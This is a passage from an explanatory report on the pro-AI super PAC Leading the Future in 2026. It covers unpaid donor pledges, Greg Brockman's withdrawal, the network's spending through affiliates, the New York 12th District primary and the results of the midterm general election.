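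Other critics tried to make Leading the Future's support a liability for candidates. In April, advocacy organisations urged a group of Democrats in a letter to reject that support, citing public worries about jobs, harm to children and the power of a few technology companies. Moffatt and Vlasto replied that they would keep choosing candidates based on their commitment to a national framework that creates jobs and protects users. In September, about 100 Democratic campaign staffers asked party leaders to refuse the super PAC's money, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026).

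Some polling supports the critics' strategy. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's article, describes a survey of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew had help from an AI super PAC. But Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes Leading the Future, commissioned the poll, and many voters who say they dislike a candidate's backers may still not change their vote.

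### What happened to the $100 million in pledges

In the first quarter of 2026, Leading the Future raised another $25 million, all from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reported in April that this had brought the committee's cash to over $51 million. The contributions also completed the founders' $50 million pledge.

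In February, the super PAC told Schleifer and Mike Isaac of The New York Times to expect the Brockmans' second payment by the end of March, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), which describes their reporting. The payment did not arrive in the first quarter or the second.

In June Greg Brockman told OpenAI staff in a Slack message that he and his wife had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". He did not announce this publicly, and it came out only when the Times published the message on 30 September. Leading the Future and a representative for the couple declined to comment to the paper.

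| Launch pledge | Promised | Paid in 2025 | Paid in 2026 | Not paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million | $0 |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | $50 million | $25 million | $0 | $25 million |
| Total | $100 million | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million |

The super PAC's February statement also indicates that the Brockmans had not given the missing half of their pledge to the network's nonprofit in 2025. Andreessen Horowitz's second payment also arrived in 2026, so both outstanding halves were still promises when the group announced its $125 million.

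The group's April announcement of more than $140 million has the same problem. The main super PAC had received $75.5 million by the end of March. The group may still have been counting the Brockmans' second payment, which was overdue. If so, at least $25 million of the April total never arrived.

The committee took in almost nothing in the second quarter. Its total receipts rose from $75.5 million at the end of March to $75.8 million at the end of June, and interest on its bank balance could account for nearly all of the increase. The January announcement had promised more support from industry leaders during the year, according to Axios, but no large new donor had given to the main super PAC by midsummer.

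### Why Brockman stopped giving

Brockman wrote in the Slack message that he felt "terrible" that Leading the Future kept reflecting on OpenAI and had become a distraction for the company's staff, and that he had been thinking hard about how to "turn the ship". Stan, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Brockman had also said in a May interview that he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions. This suggests that his concerns went beyond how the group reflected on OpenAI.

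Some of the pressure came from OpenAI employees, who criticised the donation as an attempt by their leaders to block AI regulation. Fearn reports that seven current employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance. That is less than 1% of what the Brockmans gave Leading the Future, so it mattered mostly as a public sign of disagreement. Guardrails Alliance later claimed that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had caused Brockman's reversal.

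OpenAI's June statement, published ten days before the Slack message, included a broader disclaimer: "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views." The company's public positions also moved away from those the super PAC had launched with. Yildirim notes that by September OpenAI was supporting two bipartisan bills that would require independent audits of AI labs.

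The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, accused OpenAI of "outright lies" about its role in creating the super PAC. The group pointed out that the Brockmans had provided about a third of the money Leading the Future had raised.

Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* bases a more specific argument on timing. Build American AI endorsed SB 315, a state AI bill, shortly after OpenAI did and after the bill had passed. Leading the Future also endorsed New York's RAISE Act, the AI safety law Bores sponsored, despite having spent millions against him. Less than a year earlier, the network had paid for a $10 million campaign to override state laws.

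The pattern is suggestive, but it does not show that OpenAI directed anyone. The network had its own reasons to soften its message as public opinion turned against it, and Transformer acknowledges that OpenAI was not the only influence on the network. By then Andreessen and Horowitz had given twice as much as the Brockmans.

### Where the money went in 2026

The main super PAC kept passing money to the rest of the network. In the first quarter it gave $5 million each to its two federal affiliates, Think Big and American Mission, on top of the $3 million for the Florida committee. In the second quarter it gave the two affiliates another $10 million each.

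| Date | Cash | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | $39.3 million | Main super PAC |
| 31 March 2026 | About $51 million | Main super PAC |
| 30 June 2026 | $31.5 million | Main super PAC |
| Latest report before 29 October 2026 | $34 million | Network |
| Early November 2026 | Just over $20 million | Network |

The affiliates' reports give less detail about who ultimately received the money. According to Bot Mutiny, American Mission reported paying $17.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big reported paying $21.3 million to Lantern Production Consultants. Both recipients are new Delaware companies, and the payments covered services ranging from advertising to consulting. The Campaign Legal Center argued in its complaint to the FEC that this arrangement hides the real vendors, whose names committees must disclose. Leading the Future has defended its tactics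 as legal. As of late October, the FEC had not ruled on the complaint because it did not have enough members to act.

The network's most prominent contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, where it spent more than $8.1 million against Bores. According to Stan, Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which is more than two-fifths of what the two networks spent on all primaries.

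Bores finished second to Micah Lasher. This was only a limited victory for Leading the Future, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said afterwards that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". The result doesn't neatly fit Carson's prediction, since his network outspent its opponent and lost.

### The general election

Leading the Future was much more cautious in the autumn. It had spent $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October, only 31% of it on competitive ones. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a nonprofit that monitors campaign finance, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public "despises the data center buildout". A Public First spokesperson said that Leading the Future was "going dark" and that its biggest backers were "walking away". The Brockmans had walked away, but Andreessen Horowitz had paid its pledge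 in full. Public First had spent only $1.1 million on the general election by then.

Leading the Future entered only one competitive race, for the Senate in South Carolina. Its affiliates spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham, who lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". The network eventually spent about $10 million on the general election. Given how little it had spent on competitive races by 26 October, most of the money it added in the last week probably went to Graham.

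Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow (2026) concluded in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that pro-AI super PACs had struggled to turn spending into victories. But party mattered at least as much as AI policy. According to a Fortune tally cited by Stan, most Republicans supported by either AI network lost, including candidates backed by Public First.

AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts the combined total for crypto and AI super PACs at $250 million and reports that most of their spending in competitive races went to losing candidates. White warns against judging such groups by their overall win rates, because they can raise those rates easily by supporting safe candidates. Fairshake, for example, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive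 ones.

The crypto industry also spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. Fairshake had helped unseat him in 2024. White argues that these groups' influence in Congress depends on lawmakers fearing them, and that a loss of that size reduces that fear.

Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election, according to press reports in early November. That was more than enough to pay for another general election campaign like the one it had just run. The committee's post-election report, covering activity up to 23 November, was due at the FEC on 3 December 2026.
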